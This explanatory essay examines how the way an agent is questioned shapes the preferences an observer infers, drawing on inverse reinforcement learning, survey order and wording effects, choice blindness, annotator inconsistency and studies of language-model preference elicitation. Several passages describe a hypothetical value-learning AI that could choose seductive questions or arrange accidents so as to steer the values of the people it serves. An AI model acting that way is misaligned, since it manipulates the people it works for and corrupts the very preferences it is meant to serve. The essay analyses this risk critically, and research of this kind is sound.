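# How the way an agent is questioned shapes the preferences an observer infers from it

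## What is being claimed, and what does it take to infer a preference?

Preference inference means working out what an agent wants from what it says or does. Pollsters infer preferences from answers and economists from purchases. AI researchers use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer them from recorded behaviour, so that they can give a machine a goal that its designers could not write down by hand. In each case an observer, who may be a person or an AI system, asks a question, offers a choice or sets a task, all of which are forms of elicitation. The observer then uses the response to attribute a preference to the agent, called the agent's apparent preference. A recurring worry in this literature is that an apparent preference may depend more on the elicitation than on the agent.

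Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, illustrated the worry with a deliberately extreme example. An AI system that does not know whether a person values cake or death can ask. The person answers "cake" to a dull question but "death" to a sufficiently seductive or manipulative one, so it is unclear what the person wants. The pair of options comes from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard, and Armstrong had used it before in a related puzzle, *Cake, or death!*.

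Perhaps the person wants cake, and the seductive question misled them. Perhaps the person wants death, and the dull question failed to bring it out. Each of these readings charges the person with one mistake. But there is also a reading with no mistakes in it at all, on which the person wants cake in worlds where the AI asked the dull question and death in worlds where it asked the seductive one. As a table of how much the person values each outcome, this conditional reading looks like this:

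| | AI asked the dull question | AI asked the seductive question |
|---|---|---|
| Person gets cake | 1 | 0 |
| Person gets death | 0 | 1 |

An observer who assumes that people are rational has to end up with something like this table, because no single ranking of cake and death produces both answers. Armstrong calls this the "overfitting utility" problem. A utility function assigns each possible world a number for how much someone values it, and a model overfits when it has so many adjustable parts that it would have matched any data. The table fits two answers with two columns, and it could fit a hundred answers just as perfectly with a hundred columns. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the general point that any history of behaviour is consistent with some utility function, since one can always write down a function that rates that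 history above every other. Even a creature that only twitches, an example from AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, maximises some such function.

Testing on new data usually exposes an overfitted model, but not here. In the discussion under *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), Armstrong separates a model that predicts what people will do from a model that translates their actions into values. The observer can have a predictive model that correctly forecasts "death" after every seductive question and then write the conditional reading to match those forecasts, so their accuracy adds no support for the reading.

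Telling the AI that people's preferences may not refer to its own actions, including asking questions, does not rule out the conditional reading. A question, once asked, is a pattern of vibrations in the air, and the observer can restate the conditional reading in terms of those vibrations. If the designers rule those out as well, the observer can use any other event that follows the seductive question but not the dull one. In Armstrong's heroin example, an AI forces heroin on someone, who then asks for more. An observer that assumes the person is rational can conclude that they like heroin whenever X happens, where X is an unrelated event that accompanies the forced dose and never occurs without it. In his cruder example, someone with a gun pointed at them reports that they are maximally happy. Any sensible observer concludes that they are lying, but one that assumes they are rational concludes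 that they enjoy having the gun pointed at them.

Forbidding preferences that depend on circumstances of this sort would exclude some that are real. John Broome's character Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. His preferences run in a circle until "staying at home" is split into two outcomes, staying at home after an offer of Rome and staying at home after an offer of mountaineering. They then form a straight ranking. Broome objected that anyone with unlimited freedom to split outcomes can make any choices look consistent, so consistency no longer rules anything out. Filipović takes up the same worry in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. But splitting outcomes correctly describes a guest who prefers a big apple to an orange and an orange to a small apple, yet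 takes the small apple when the only other one in the bowl is big, because taking the big one would be rude. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) argues that standard decision theory starts from a description of the options and gives no way to judge whether that description is legitimate. The observer therefore has to decide on other grounds whether a seductive wording is more like politeness or more like a trick.

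Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected to Armstrong that nobody would build an observer like this. The usual model, he argued, treats a person's preferences as hidden facts that are fixed before the AI acts and that cause the person's words, and the AI updates its beliefs about those facts in the ordinary Bayesian way. Armstrong answered that assuming perfect rationality and fitting a utility function is also Bayesian, and that it always yields an over-complicated function that fits. Both can be right, because a preference for cake after dull questions and death after seductive ones could have been fixed since birth and so meet Christiano's requirement. A good model of when people's words fail to reflect their preferences would exclude it, or at least make it look far-fetched. Christiano agreed that such a model would be very hard to build and doubted that anyone would manage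 it.

### Reward functions, policies and planners

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines the parts such a model must contain. A reward function, R, represents what the agent wants by assigning a number to each situation and action. A policy, π, specifies what the agent would do in every situation. A planner, p, is the process that turns a reward function into a policy, including any mistakes and biases. A planner and a reward function form a compatible pair when they produce the observed policy, so that p(R) = π.

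The person's policy in Cake or Death is to answer "cake" to the dull question and "death" to the seductive one. Three pairs of a reward and a planner are compatible with this policy. The first pairs a reward for cake with a planner that seductive wording can fool. The second pairs a reward for death with a planner that dull wording inhibits. The third, the conditional reading, pairs a complicated reward with a planner that never errs. The observer sees only the policy, which is the same in all three cases.

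The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the goal of IRL as recovering a reward function from a set of expert demonstrations, usually by choosing a form for the function with adjustable parameters and searching for the values that best explain what the expert did. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes IRL as inverting a model of the expert's planning.

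This can work well with a competent agent. Suppose a driver chooses each morning between a free road and a road with a £3 toll, and cares only about time and money. The reward for a trip is minus the minutes it takes, minus w times the pounds it costs. The observer wants to know w, the number of minutes the driver would give up to save a pound. On a day when the toll road saves 15 minutes, the driver pays, so 3w is less than 15 and w is below 5. On a day when it saves 6 minutes, the driver takes the free road, so w is above 2. On a day when it saves 9 minutes, the driver pays again, so w is below 3. After these three mornings, the observer knows that w is between 2 and 3 and can predict choices on roads the driver has never used. For example, the driver would give up 8 to 12 minutes to avoid a £4 toll, so will pay it if the road saves 15 minutes.

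The observer inferred the driver's preference without asking the driver anything, by assuming that nothing else about the roads mattered, that the driver knew the travel times, and that the driver picked the better option. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes IRL in general as relying on a similar assumption, that the agent acts at least approximately optimally.

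Many methods relax the assumption by allowing for random slips. They suppose that an agent picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(βR), where R is the option's reward and β measures how reliably the agent chooses well. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and at high β it nearly always picks the best option. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's errors are often systematic, and that this kind of inference goes wrong when someone makes the same mistake repeatedly. Cake or Death is an example. Suppose the person always answers as described, and the observer fits one fixed reward for cake and one for death, treating everything else as noise. If the observer asks the two questions equally often, half the answers are "cake" and half are "death", so the observer infers that the person is indifferent. If the observer changes only the mix of questions, asking the seductive one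 three times out of four, then exp(β(R(death) − R(cake))) must equal 3, and the observer infers that the same person prefers death by about 1.1/β.

People's mistakes matter more when the aim is to improve on what they do. In value learning, an AI system learns what people value, by IRL or other means, so that it can act on those values. Rohin Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* contrasts this with the large part of IRL research that aims at imitation. A system that imitates people can at best match them, while one that has learned what they value could do better. Shah argues that this requires a good model of people's mistakes, since otherwise the system cannot tell their goals from their mistakes.

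The earlier puzzle shows how heavily a value learner can rely on a single answer. An agent thinks it equally likely that cake is good and that death is good, and it can supply either one cake or three deaths, each worth 1 if it is the right thing to supply. If it acts without asking, its best option is three deaths, with an expected value of 1.5. If it first asks its programmer and follows the answer, it has an even chance of making one cake, worth 1, or causing three deaths, worth 3 in total, so the expected value is 2. It therefore asks, as its designers would hope. This calculation assumes that the answer completely settles which is good. That assumption fails if a second question would draw the opposite answer, and an agent that can produce more deaths than cakes may then have a reason to prefer one question to the other. A later section discusses this problem.

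The difficulty also arises outside IRL. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimisation, two methods for training language models on people's judgements of their outputs, both rely on the assumption that a reward or utility function models human preferences well.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

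The claim that the way you ask determines the preference you find can mean at least three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The claim that questioning shapes inferred preferences can mean that an agent's answers vary with the question. Whether this question-dependence occurs is an empirical matter. Some of the variation comes from frames, which are features of how a choice is presented, such as wording or order, that don't change the options. Survey researchers have found large effects from question order alone.

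The same answers can also fit many different preferences. This problem, called underdetermination, would remain even if everybody answered every question the same way every time. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give three simple sources of it, even for an agent that never errs. A reward function that gives every action the same number makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits anything. Multiplying all the rewards by ten doesn't change any choice. And the observer may not have seen enough behaviour to separate two candidates. More data can fix the last problem, and rescaling hardly matters. Underdetermination is harder to resolve when the agent may be mistaken. Suppose the driver on the toll road believes that it saves twice as much time as it really does. The driver's choices on the same three mornings then imply that w is between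 4 and 6 instead of between 2 and 3, so the driver values money about twice as highly as the observer thought. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor gave Armstrong a similar example. People may like apples, or they may not like them and irrationally act as though they did, and no amount of watching them eat apples will show which is true.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this ambiguity from the possibility that the observer's model of how behaviour relates to preferences may be wrong. In practice, reducing one problem tends to worsen the other. If the model leaves no room for error, the observer has to draw absurd conclusions, such as that a person enjoys having a gun pointed at them. But, as *Training human models is an unsolved problem* observes, the more room a model leaves for actions that do not reflect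 values, the less the actions determine the values.

Finally, it can mean that the questioning changes the agent, which we will call influence. Someone who has never thought about a subject may form an opinion while answering and keep it afterwards. In *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, Armstrong suggests that a view a person holds more or less by accident can grow stronger when attacked until it becomes part of who they are. If so, a hostile question would help create the conviction it was supposed to measure.

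An observer can partly separate influence from question-dependence by asking the dull question, then the seductive one, then the dull one again. If the person returns to "cake", the wording was moving the answer. If the person now says "death" to the dull question, the seductive question may have had a lasting effect, though a wish to appear consistent could produce the same answer, at least for a while. Repetition helps much less with underdetermination, because every compatible pair already predicts whatever the person does.

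### Confused learners, and a strong and a weak claim

A confused learner is an agent whose answers do not come from settled preferences. There are two kinds, which call for different treatment. Some are still discovering a preference they already have. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a film viewer who tries a range of genres before finding out that they enjoy thrillers most, and whose early choices mislead an observer who takes them at face value. Others do not yet have a preference for further experience to uncover. Armstrong thinks it is the wrong question to ask for the "true" values of someone whose survey answers depend on the order of the questions.

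A person who has firm preferences but lies about them or pursues them clumsily is not a confused learner. Someone can also be a confused learner about copyright law but not about whether to feed their children.

The strong claim is that an observer can make almost any preference appear. Another post by Armstrong states it most bluntly in its title, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, but the post includes a condition that people tend to omit. The values an observer finds depend on strong assumptions about how rational the agent is, and an observer free to choose those assumptions can find any values. Armstrong and Mindermann later proved this formally. Their proof concerns how an observer interprets answers. The questioner doesn't have to get a contented person to ask for death, because an observer who can choose any assumptions about rationality can treat the answer "cake" as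 a mistake. The proof doesn't support the separate claim that a clever enough questioner could get almost any answer out of almost anybody.

The weak claim is that an observer can make many different preferences appear on matters that the agent has not settled. Armstrong's version, which he offers as a bet rather than a finding, is that people are most changeable on the issues they have thought about least. How widely the weak claim applies depends on how much people have settled. In the discussion under Shah's post, one commenter granted that most people's values might stay undetermined even from today onwards, but denied that this is true of everyone. He hoped that the things he now considers most important would rarely depend on the order in which he met new arguments. Shah was less sure. He thought it broadly correct that someone who hears one convincing moral argument and not another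 could end up with different life goals, including goals they had reflected on.

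## How much do people's answers change with the question?

Armstrong's case for the weak claim starts with a 1948 survey about journalists. American pollsters asked one group whether the United States should admit Communist reporters and let them send news home. They asked a second group the same question, but first asked whether a Communist country such as Russia should admit American reporters. Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley published the results in 1950, and *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* quotes four percentages from them.

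*Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) supports Armstrong's two figures for Communist reporters. It reports that 37% said yes when that question came first and 73% when it came second, compared with Armstrong's 36% and 73%. It does not give the figures for American reporters, which Armstrong puts at 90% and 66%, but a repeat of the experiment in 1980 found a similar pattern. The 1980 percentages in the table below come from counts in Smith's *Conditional Order Effects* (1982). Smith's column headings contradict his description of the result, and the table follows the description.

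| Year | Should this country admit these reporters? | Yes, when asked first | Yes, when asked second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | United States, Communist reporters | 37% | 73% |
| 1948 | Communist country, American reporters | 90% | 66% |
| 1980 | United States, Russian reporters | 57% | 76% |
| 1980 | Russia, American reporters | 83% | 66% |

Each person answered the questions in only one order, so we can't tell which people would have answered differently in the other. But if the two groups were alike, the 36-point gap in 1948 means that at least 36% of Americans would have changed their answer about Communist reporters if the order had been switched. By 1980 this minimum had fallen to 19%.

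The usual explanation is a norm of even treatment. Someone who has just said that Russia should let American reporters in finds it awkward to keep Russian ones out. Someone who has just refused the Russians finds it awkward to demand entry for Americans. Smith's breakdown fits this. Nearly everyone who would admit Russian reporters also wanted Russia to admit American ones, whichever question came first. Among those who would keep the Russians out, 40% still wanted access for Americans when that question came first, but only 22% did when they had already refused the Russians. (The comparison is rough, as Smith notes, because the order also changed who refused.)

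On this explanation, the earlier question works more like an argument than a trick. It reminds people of a principle that many of them hold, and they may stand by the answer they give afterwards. But the percentages are also consistent with people feeling cornered and going back to their old view the next day.

Stark and colleagues reasoned that the effect should appear only where people accept the norm, favour one party over the other, and don't think of the norm until the second question. They tested this by asking whether businesses and labour unions should be allowed to give money to political campaigns, as part of a project that surveyed 25,640 people in 12 countries between 2013 and 2015. In the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, where the conditions held, support for business contributions was four to six points higher when people had already answered about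 unions. The same experiment had produced a ten-point gap in the United States in 1947. In Germany, Norway and Sweden, where people judged the two kinds of contribution about equally, the researchers found no reliable effect.

Abortion questions produce an order effect that is harder to interpret. In 1979, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to have a legal abortion. Support was 12.6 points lower among people who had just been asked about abortion when the baby is likely to have a serious defect. When Stark and colleagues repeated the experiment in 14 samples, the drop reached 20.8 points in one German sample, but there was no reliable change in Japan.

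People may interpret the general question differently when it comes second. Having just answered a question about birth defects, they may assume the interviewer now means women with no such reason. If so, they are answering a different question, and their preferences haven't changed. Or wanting no more children may look like a weaker reason right after a serious defect. Smith found the same 13-point drop among people who approved of abortion for birth defects and people who didn't. That counts against the idea that people subtract the birth-defect cases from the general question, since those who disapproved had nothing to subtract. But the first question may still change what everyone takes the second to mean.

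Wording can matter as much as order. In a 1941 report, 62% of Americans said no when asked whether the United States should allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said yes when asked whether it should forbid them. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600, one with a certain result and the other a gamble with the same average result. 72% chose the certain programme when it was described as saving 200 people, but 22% did when it was described as leading to 400 deaths.

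Researchers have reproduced these findings, though they have had trouble reproducing some other well-known results in psychology. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, repeated thirteen effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples. These effects included the disease problem, the allow/forbid question and the reporters question, whose American version used North Korea as the Communist country. All three were among the ten effects that replicated consistently, and results differed little between laboratory and online samples or between samples from the United States and abroad.

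### Prices, gambles and switched answers

Surveys mostly compare different people, but Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic got contradictory answers from the same people in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They offered students pairs of bets with nearly equal average winnings. In a typical pair, one bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4, with a small loss otherwise, and the other gave a 33% chance of winning $16. The students chose between the bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

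If a higher price means a stronger preference, no single ranking of the two bets fits both answers. An observer who offers choices concludes that these students like safe bets, while one who asks for prices concludes that they like long shots. A common explanation is that someone naming a price starts from the amount to be won and doesn't lower it enough. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected a flaw in the experiments, but the reversals persisted when they ran their own in 1979 with real money and controls for the flaws they suspected.

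The prices people say they would pay can depend on a number that has nothing to do with value. In *"Coherent Arbitrariness"* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 students whether they would buy various products at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, the 20% of students with the lowest numbers offered $16 on average, and the 20% with the highest offered $56. But nearly all of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and a better wine above an ordinary one. An observer who saw only one student's prices would have noticed nothing odd, because they were in a sensible order and only their general level was arbitrary.

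This result is less secure than the reversals. When Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis used the same procedure in 2012, they found very weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods and none on the prices of simple gambles. Klein and colleagues reproduced a different kind of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts people's estimates of facts such as the height of Mount Everest. But those estimates are beliefs, and a number that distorts them won't necessarily change what people want.

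In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg changed people's answers after they had given them. 160 people rated their agreement with moral statements on a questionnaire. A concealed slip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements, so that someone who had agreed with one appeared to have agreed with its opposite. When the experimenters asked people to read out and explain their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. Many argued fluently for the position they had just rejected.

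People who went along with the form may not have changed their minds. Some may have assumed that they had misread the statement, or not wanted to make a fuss. In a follow-up, *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg and colleagues looked for lasting changes. After receiving false feedback about their answers on political issues, 140 people rated the same issues again later in the session and a week afterwards. Their views had shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had given reasons for the false answers. So the questioning here influenced people's views, and asking them to justify an answer, which looks like a way of checking it, increased the influence.

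### The same question on another day

People also change their answers when the wording stays the same. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked the same people in ten sessions over two weeks which of two patients should receive a scarce kidney. Only the order of presentation varied between sessions. On controversial cases, people changed their answers 10% to 18% of the time on average. The spread around those averages was 14 to 15 percentage points, which suggests that some people hardly ever changed their answers while others often did. Changes were more common when people responded slowly or found the case difficult.

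Most answers about kidneys stayed the same, even on the hard cases. The political scientist Philip Converse had found much less stability in the 1960s. When interviewers put the same political questions to the same Americans months apart, the answers on several issues were so weakly related that many people seemed to be answering at random. He concluded that they had no opinion to report. Researchers call such responses non-attitudes, meaning answers people give to be cooperative, or to avoid looking ignorant, when they have no view. Offering a "don't know" option changes the results, as one would expect if some people have no view. Schuman and Scott (1988), in *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments*, report that this effect appeared in 1974 on a question about how courts treat criminals, and generally held up in 1982.

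In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the same thing happens when annotators rate the outputs of language models for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In PRISM, a public collection of such ratings on a 100-point scale, they found 683 cases in which the same annotator had rated two nearly identical exchanges. The two scores differed by 15 points or more in 20% of these cases. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" (a greeting and an offer of help) at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

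The researchers then looked for the causes of 44 of these inconsistent cases, in which the exchange was identical both times. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and attributed 14 to preferences constructed on the spot. In one of those 14, an annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on which thought came first. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unfinished opinion.

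The 44 cases were all inconsistent to begin with, so these proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. Ghafouri and colleagues also count an inconsistency as a non-attitude when the content gives nobody a reason to have a preference, so their finding that every inconsistency about generic content was a non-attitude is close to true by definition. And PRISM participants rated up to four models' replies to the same prompt together, so an annotator with a steady taste in greetings could have scored the greeting 100 next to three poor replies and 10 next to three good ones.

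PluriHarms, a dataset of annotators' ratings of how harmful requests are, gives cleaner evidence about the effect of wording. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of requests that they judged to mean the same thing. In 71% of 281 comparisons, an annotator's two scores were within 15 points of each other, but in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version that mentioned maximising power output. Someone skimming the list might have taken the second version for an engineering question.

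The inconsistency also affected the overall results. The more consistent half of annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the other half did, and leaving out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators tend to be more permissive and that their inconsistency doesn't simply average out. The scale may partly explain this pattern, since an annotator who gives nearly everything a score close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

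### Answers that stay put

Some answers barely change with question order. In the abortion experiments, order shifted answers to the question about birth defects by no more than 3.5 points in each of the 14 samples, though it shifted answers to the paired question by as much as 20. In most countries, around nine in ten people said yes to the birth defects question, which left little room for an increase. But order also made little difference in the United States and Japan, where the figure was closer to seven in ten.

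Another study of the PRISM annotators found more stable answers. Before rating anything, the annotators had said, on scales from 0 to 100, how important it was to them that an AI system be factual, safe, creative and so on. PRISM's designers had shuffled the list for each person. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared the answers of 1,396 people by position in the list and found that position changed the average answer by at most 1.4 points. That is less than a tenth of the typical difference between people on any of the items, and taken together the shifts were no larger than chance would produce.

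The greeting that got 10, 50 and 100 also comes from PRISM, so the same group of people can be steady on one kind of question and erratic on another. But the two findings measure different things. Chen and colleagues compared averages across people, and the annotators stated their priorities only once. An average can stay the same while individuals' answers change in opposite directions. Smith found this in a survey that asked about confidence in big companies, sometimes after six gloomy statements about society. Among people who agreed with three of the statements, the share with a great deal of confidence fell from 33% to 10% when they heard the statements first. Among the small group who agreed with none, the share rose.

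A stable answer can also be a poor guide to what someone will choose. Chen and colleagues found that longer replies to the same prompt scored higher, by 5.6 points for each standard deviation of length, although nobody had asked the annotators whether length mattered to them. The researchers also counted text features meant to represent the qualities they had asked about, such as cautious phrases for safety. Annotators who called a quality important did not, on average, give noticeably more weight to the matching feature, but they did give relatively higher scores to models that other people saw as strong on that quality. Their stated priorities were therefore related to their ratings, but an observer who relied on those priorities alone would have missed much of what influenced the ratings.

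### Are preferences made in answering, or reported with error?

There are two competing explanations for these results. The first is that people have a preference before anyone asks, and their answers report it with error. The second, which Slovic called the construction of preference, is that people form a preference while they answer, from whatever considerations come to mind. The political scientist John Zaller gave a version of this second explanation for politics. In his account, people hold many considerations about an issue, some on each side, and different questions bring different samples of them to mind.

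If people report a fixed preference with random error, repeating the question should help an observer identify that preference. Suppose each of ten answers about a kidney patient has an independent 14% chance of being wrong. The chance that half or more are wrong is below 1%, so an observer who takes the majority answer will almost always be right. Errors should also be more common when the options are nearly equal in value, which fits the finding that people changed their answers more on cases they found hard. Choosing between options and pricing them should produce the same ranking in the long run, because random errors don't favour either option.

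Construction predicts that collecting more answers won't establish what people prefer. Ten surveys that asked about the Communist reporters first would each find about 37% support, and ten that asked about them second would each find about 73%. An observer who pooled all twenty would get 55%, but that figure would depend on how many surveys used each order. The mix of questions had the same effect in Cake or Death.

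The students' reversals are hard to explain as random error, because they went overwhelmingly one way, but random error could explain the kidney answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some variable answers are best treated as weak preferences, since an annotator who picks A over B in three contexts out of four does lean towards A. But they object to treating every inconsistency this way. An annotator rating "Hello" may have no leaning at all, and one whose answers change with the wording has a leaning that the model shouldn't learn.

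But errors can be systematic. Someone who believes in fixed preferences can say that naming a price pulls people towards the biggest prize, or that a question about Russia makes people briefly too hostile. Ghafouri and colleagues discuss a technical version of this reply, in which the statistical model gets extra parameters for each annotator and each item. They answer that a response with no information calls for different treatment from one that is informative as long as the wording stays the same. That is a good reason to keep the categories separate, but it doesn't refute the reply, because a fixed preference plus a separate bias for each wording can reproduce any pattern that construction can. In the terms of the first section, these are different compatible pairs for the same policy, and further experiments of this kind won't distinguish them unless someone first says which biases to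 expect.

### From changeable to manipulable

Armstrong thinks that at least most of the people who answered the question about reporters constructed their preferences in response to the questioning. He supposes that a few had firm views on press freedom or national security, and that the rest had a mild attachment to both, with the first question bringing one of the two to mind. He compares asking for their real view to asking whether Argentina really won the 1986 World Cup, in which Diego Maradona scored one of Argentina's goals with his hand. Argentina is the official winner, and there may be no further fact about whether it really won.

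He then extends the argument to the principles by which people form opinions. When a new moral issue comes up, several principles may fit it, and mood or group loyalty can determine which one a person uses. Most people have no considered view about how to revise their principles, so chance has even more influence at that level. They have settled even less about political issues that don't exist yet. If people's values depend on accidents, an agent powerful enough to arrange the accidents can choose the values. An AI system that is supposed to maximise what people value could therefore change those values. Yet without some process for resolving the open questions, the system would have no definite goal to maximise. Armstrong concludes that somebody has to choose the process, and that the choice can't be neutral. For example, people would have to decide whether the way they behave when drunk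 reveals their true values, and they would probably be sober when they decided.

The experiments show that many people's answers depend on accidental details of how they are questioned, but not that a questioner can steer people wherever it likes. In the reporters survey, changing the order of the questions moved people between two answers that each already had plenty of support, through a principle that many of them already accepted. Even with the favourable order, 27% of Americans in 1948 were unwilling to admit Communist reporters. Choice blindness comes closest to producing a view from nothing, but there the experimenters misled people about what they had said, which goes well beyond asking questions. However, each experimenter tried only one simple change and none searched for the most effective question, so a determined questioner could presumably have a larger effect.

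Armstrong's guess that people are most changeable on the issues they have thought about least also has only mixed support. Smith suspected that weak attitudes caused the large shift among people in the middle of the gloomy-statements scale, but he found almost no signs of low interest or knowledge in that group and called the idea "plausible, but unproven". Stark and colleagues found that less educated people were no more sensitive to question order. Ghafouri and colleagues couldn't predict which annotators would be inconsistent from their demographic, ideological or psychological traits. Answers about abortion also shift with the question, even though many people have thought about the subject.

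The type of question seems to predict how much answers change better than the type of person does. Answers change most when two considerations conflict and the question brings only one of them to mind, as with the reporters. They also change when people have to produce a number without a familiar scale, such as a price for a gamble or a score for a greeting. They change least when one consideration dominates, as with birth defects, or when the question asks for a plain comparison, such as a keyboard against a trackball.

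That pattern supports a fairly broad version of the weak claim, because the answers that change most include some to important questions, such as who may enter a country or which requests an AI system should treat as harmful. It gives little support to the idea that the right question could get almost any answer from almost anyone. The version of the strong claim that Armstrong and Mindermann proved doesn't depend on these experiments.

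## Do language models' preferences change with the question?

An observer can ask the same language model a dull question and a seductive one in separate conversations, with nothing carried over between them. Survey researchers can't do this with people, whose first answer may affect their second. If the model's answers differ, the difference comes from the question or from chance.

Researchers elicit preferences from models in three main ways. In a forced choice, they describe two outcomes, such as receiving a coffee mug and receiving $5,000, and tell the model to reply only "A" or "B". In an abstract comparison, they ask which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should take priority. In a dilemma, they place the model in a situation, such as monitoring a clinical trial, and ask which of two actions it would take. Researchers usually call the answers to abstract comparisons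 stated preferences and the choices in dilemmas revealed preferences, although a choice in a written dilemma is still only a statement of what the model would do.

### The case for coherent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that large models have coherent preferences, and much of the later work tests that claim. They wrote 500 outcomes and gave pairs of them to 23 models as forced choices. They put each pair to a model 20 times, ten in each order, and recorded how often it picked each outcome. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and predicts that

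P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the language model should pick the better one about 76% of the time.

When a language model has no consistent ranking, no set of utilities will predict its choices well. Mazeika and colleagues tested fitted utilities on pairs they had left out of the fitting. GPT-4o's utilities predicted its choices 92.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% for a simulated respondent that answered at random. Circular preferences, like those of Maurice and his holidays, occurred in fewer than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

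These results rule out random answers, but they don't show that another kind of question would produce the same ranking. A model could answer two kinds of question consistently and still rank the outcomes differently in each. Mazeika and colleagues varied the language, punctuation, phrasing and option labels, and sometimes put the question after long programming logs. The utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes in the two models they checked, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but every version of the question was still a forced choice.

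One of their own findings suggests that the kind of question matters. From GPT-4o's forced choices they calculated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also note that the same model, asked outright, may deny preferring one country's people to another's. They take the calculated rate to be the model's implicit value, whereas an observer who trusted direct answers would conclude that it values everyone equally. (The rate itself is delicate. The fitted utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, so a modest difference in utility becomes a large ratio of lives.)

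### Indifference or a habit of picking one letter?

Models sometimes answer "A" whichever outcome is listed first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow a tie. GPT-4o, choosing between $3,000 and a car, said "A" in both orders, but it chose the same outcome in both orders when the sum was $10,000 or $1,000. Averaging over the two orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, and the utilities then fit better. The better fit is weak evidence for indifference, since averaging would cancel a habit of picking "A" whatever caused it. The car example is stronger evidence, because the habit appeared only where the two options were plausibly close in value.

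Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, tested the same habit in nine models, using 18 value dilemmas with 40 responses to each. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 20 times in each order. This meant it took opposite sides in the two orders, and averaging them made it look perfectly balanced. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options swapped places and took the same side 93% of the time.

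When the researchers used Anthropic's command-line tool, Opus 4.8 gave mostly the same letter in both orders on 11 of the 18 dilemmas. That fell to seven when they connected to the model directly, and to four when they also let it reason before answering. Choosing letters at random would produce about six such dilemmas. DeepSeek V4 Flash's count fell from 18 to four. As the models repeated letters less, both took much more definite sides, though for Opus 4.8 almost all of that change came with the direct connection, before reasoning was switched on.

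If the repeated letter had expressed settled indifference, the models should have stayed near 50–50 under the other conditions, but they gave definite answers instead. Those answers aren't necessarily truer. Won and colleagues say that the preferences measured with reasoning aren't the models' true values either, and while reasoning, a model might form a preference it didn't have before, much as people seem to when they name a price. The experiment does show that a 50–50 average can come from a model that hasn't engaged with the options at all.

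The order in which answers are listed can also reverse a study's conclusion. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) measures how training on different mixtures of opinion texts changes the views that models express. In most cases, listing the answers in the opposite order reversed the direction of the measured change, so whether an observer concluded that a mixture made the model more or less favourable to a view would have depended on the order used.

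The tendency to choose the first option varies between models and between topics. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, asked five models to choose between baby names, between numbers and between fictional cities, using 50 paraphrases of one question and presenting the options in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first of two names 82% of the time, while the other four models did so 51% to 57% of the time. GPT-5 Mini showed almost no order effect on names but chose the first city only 39% of the time.

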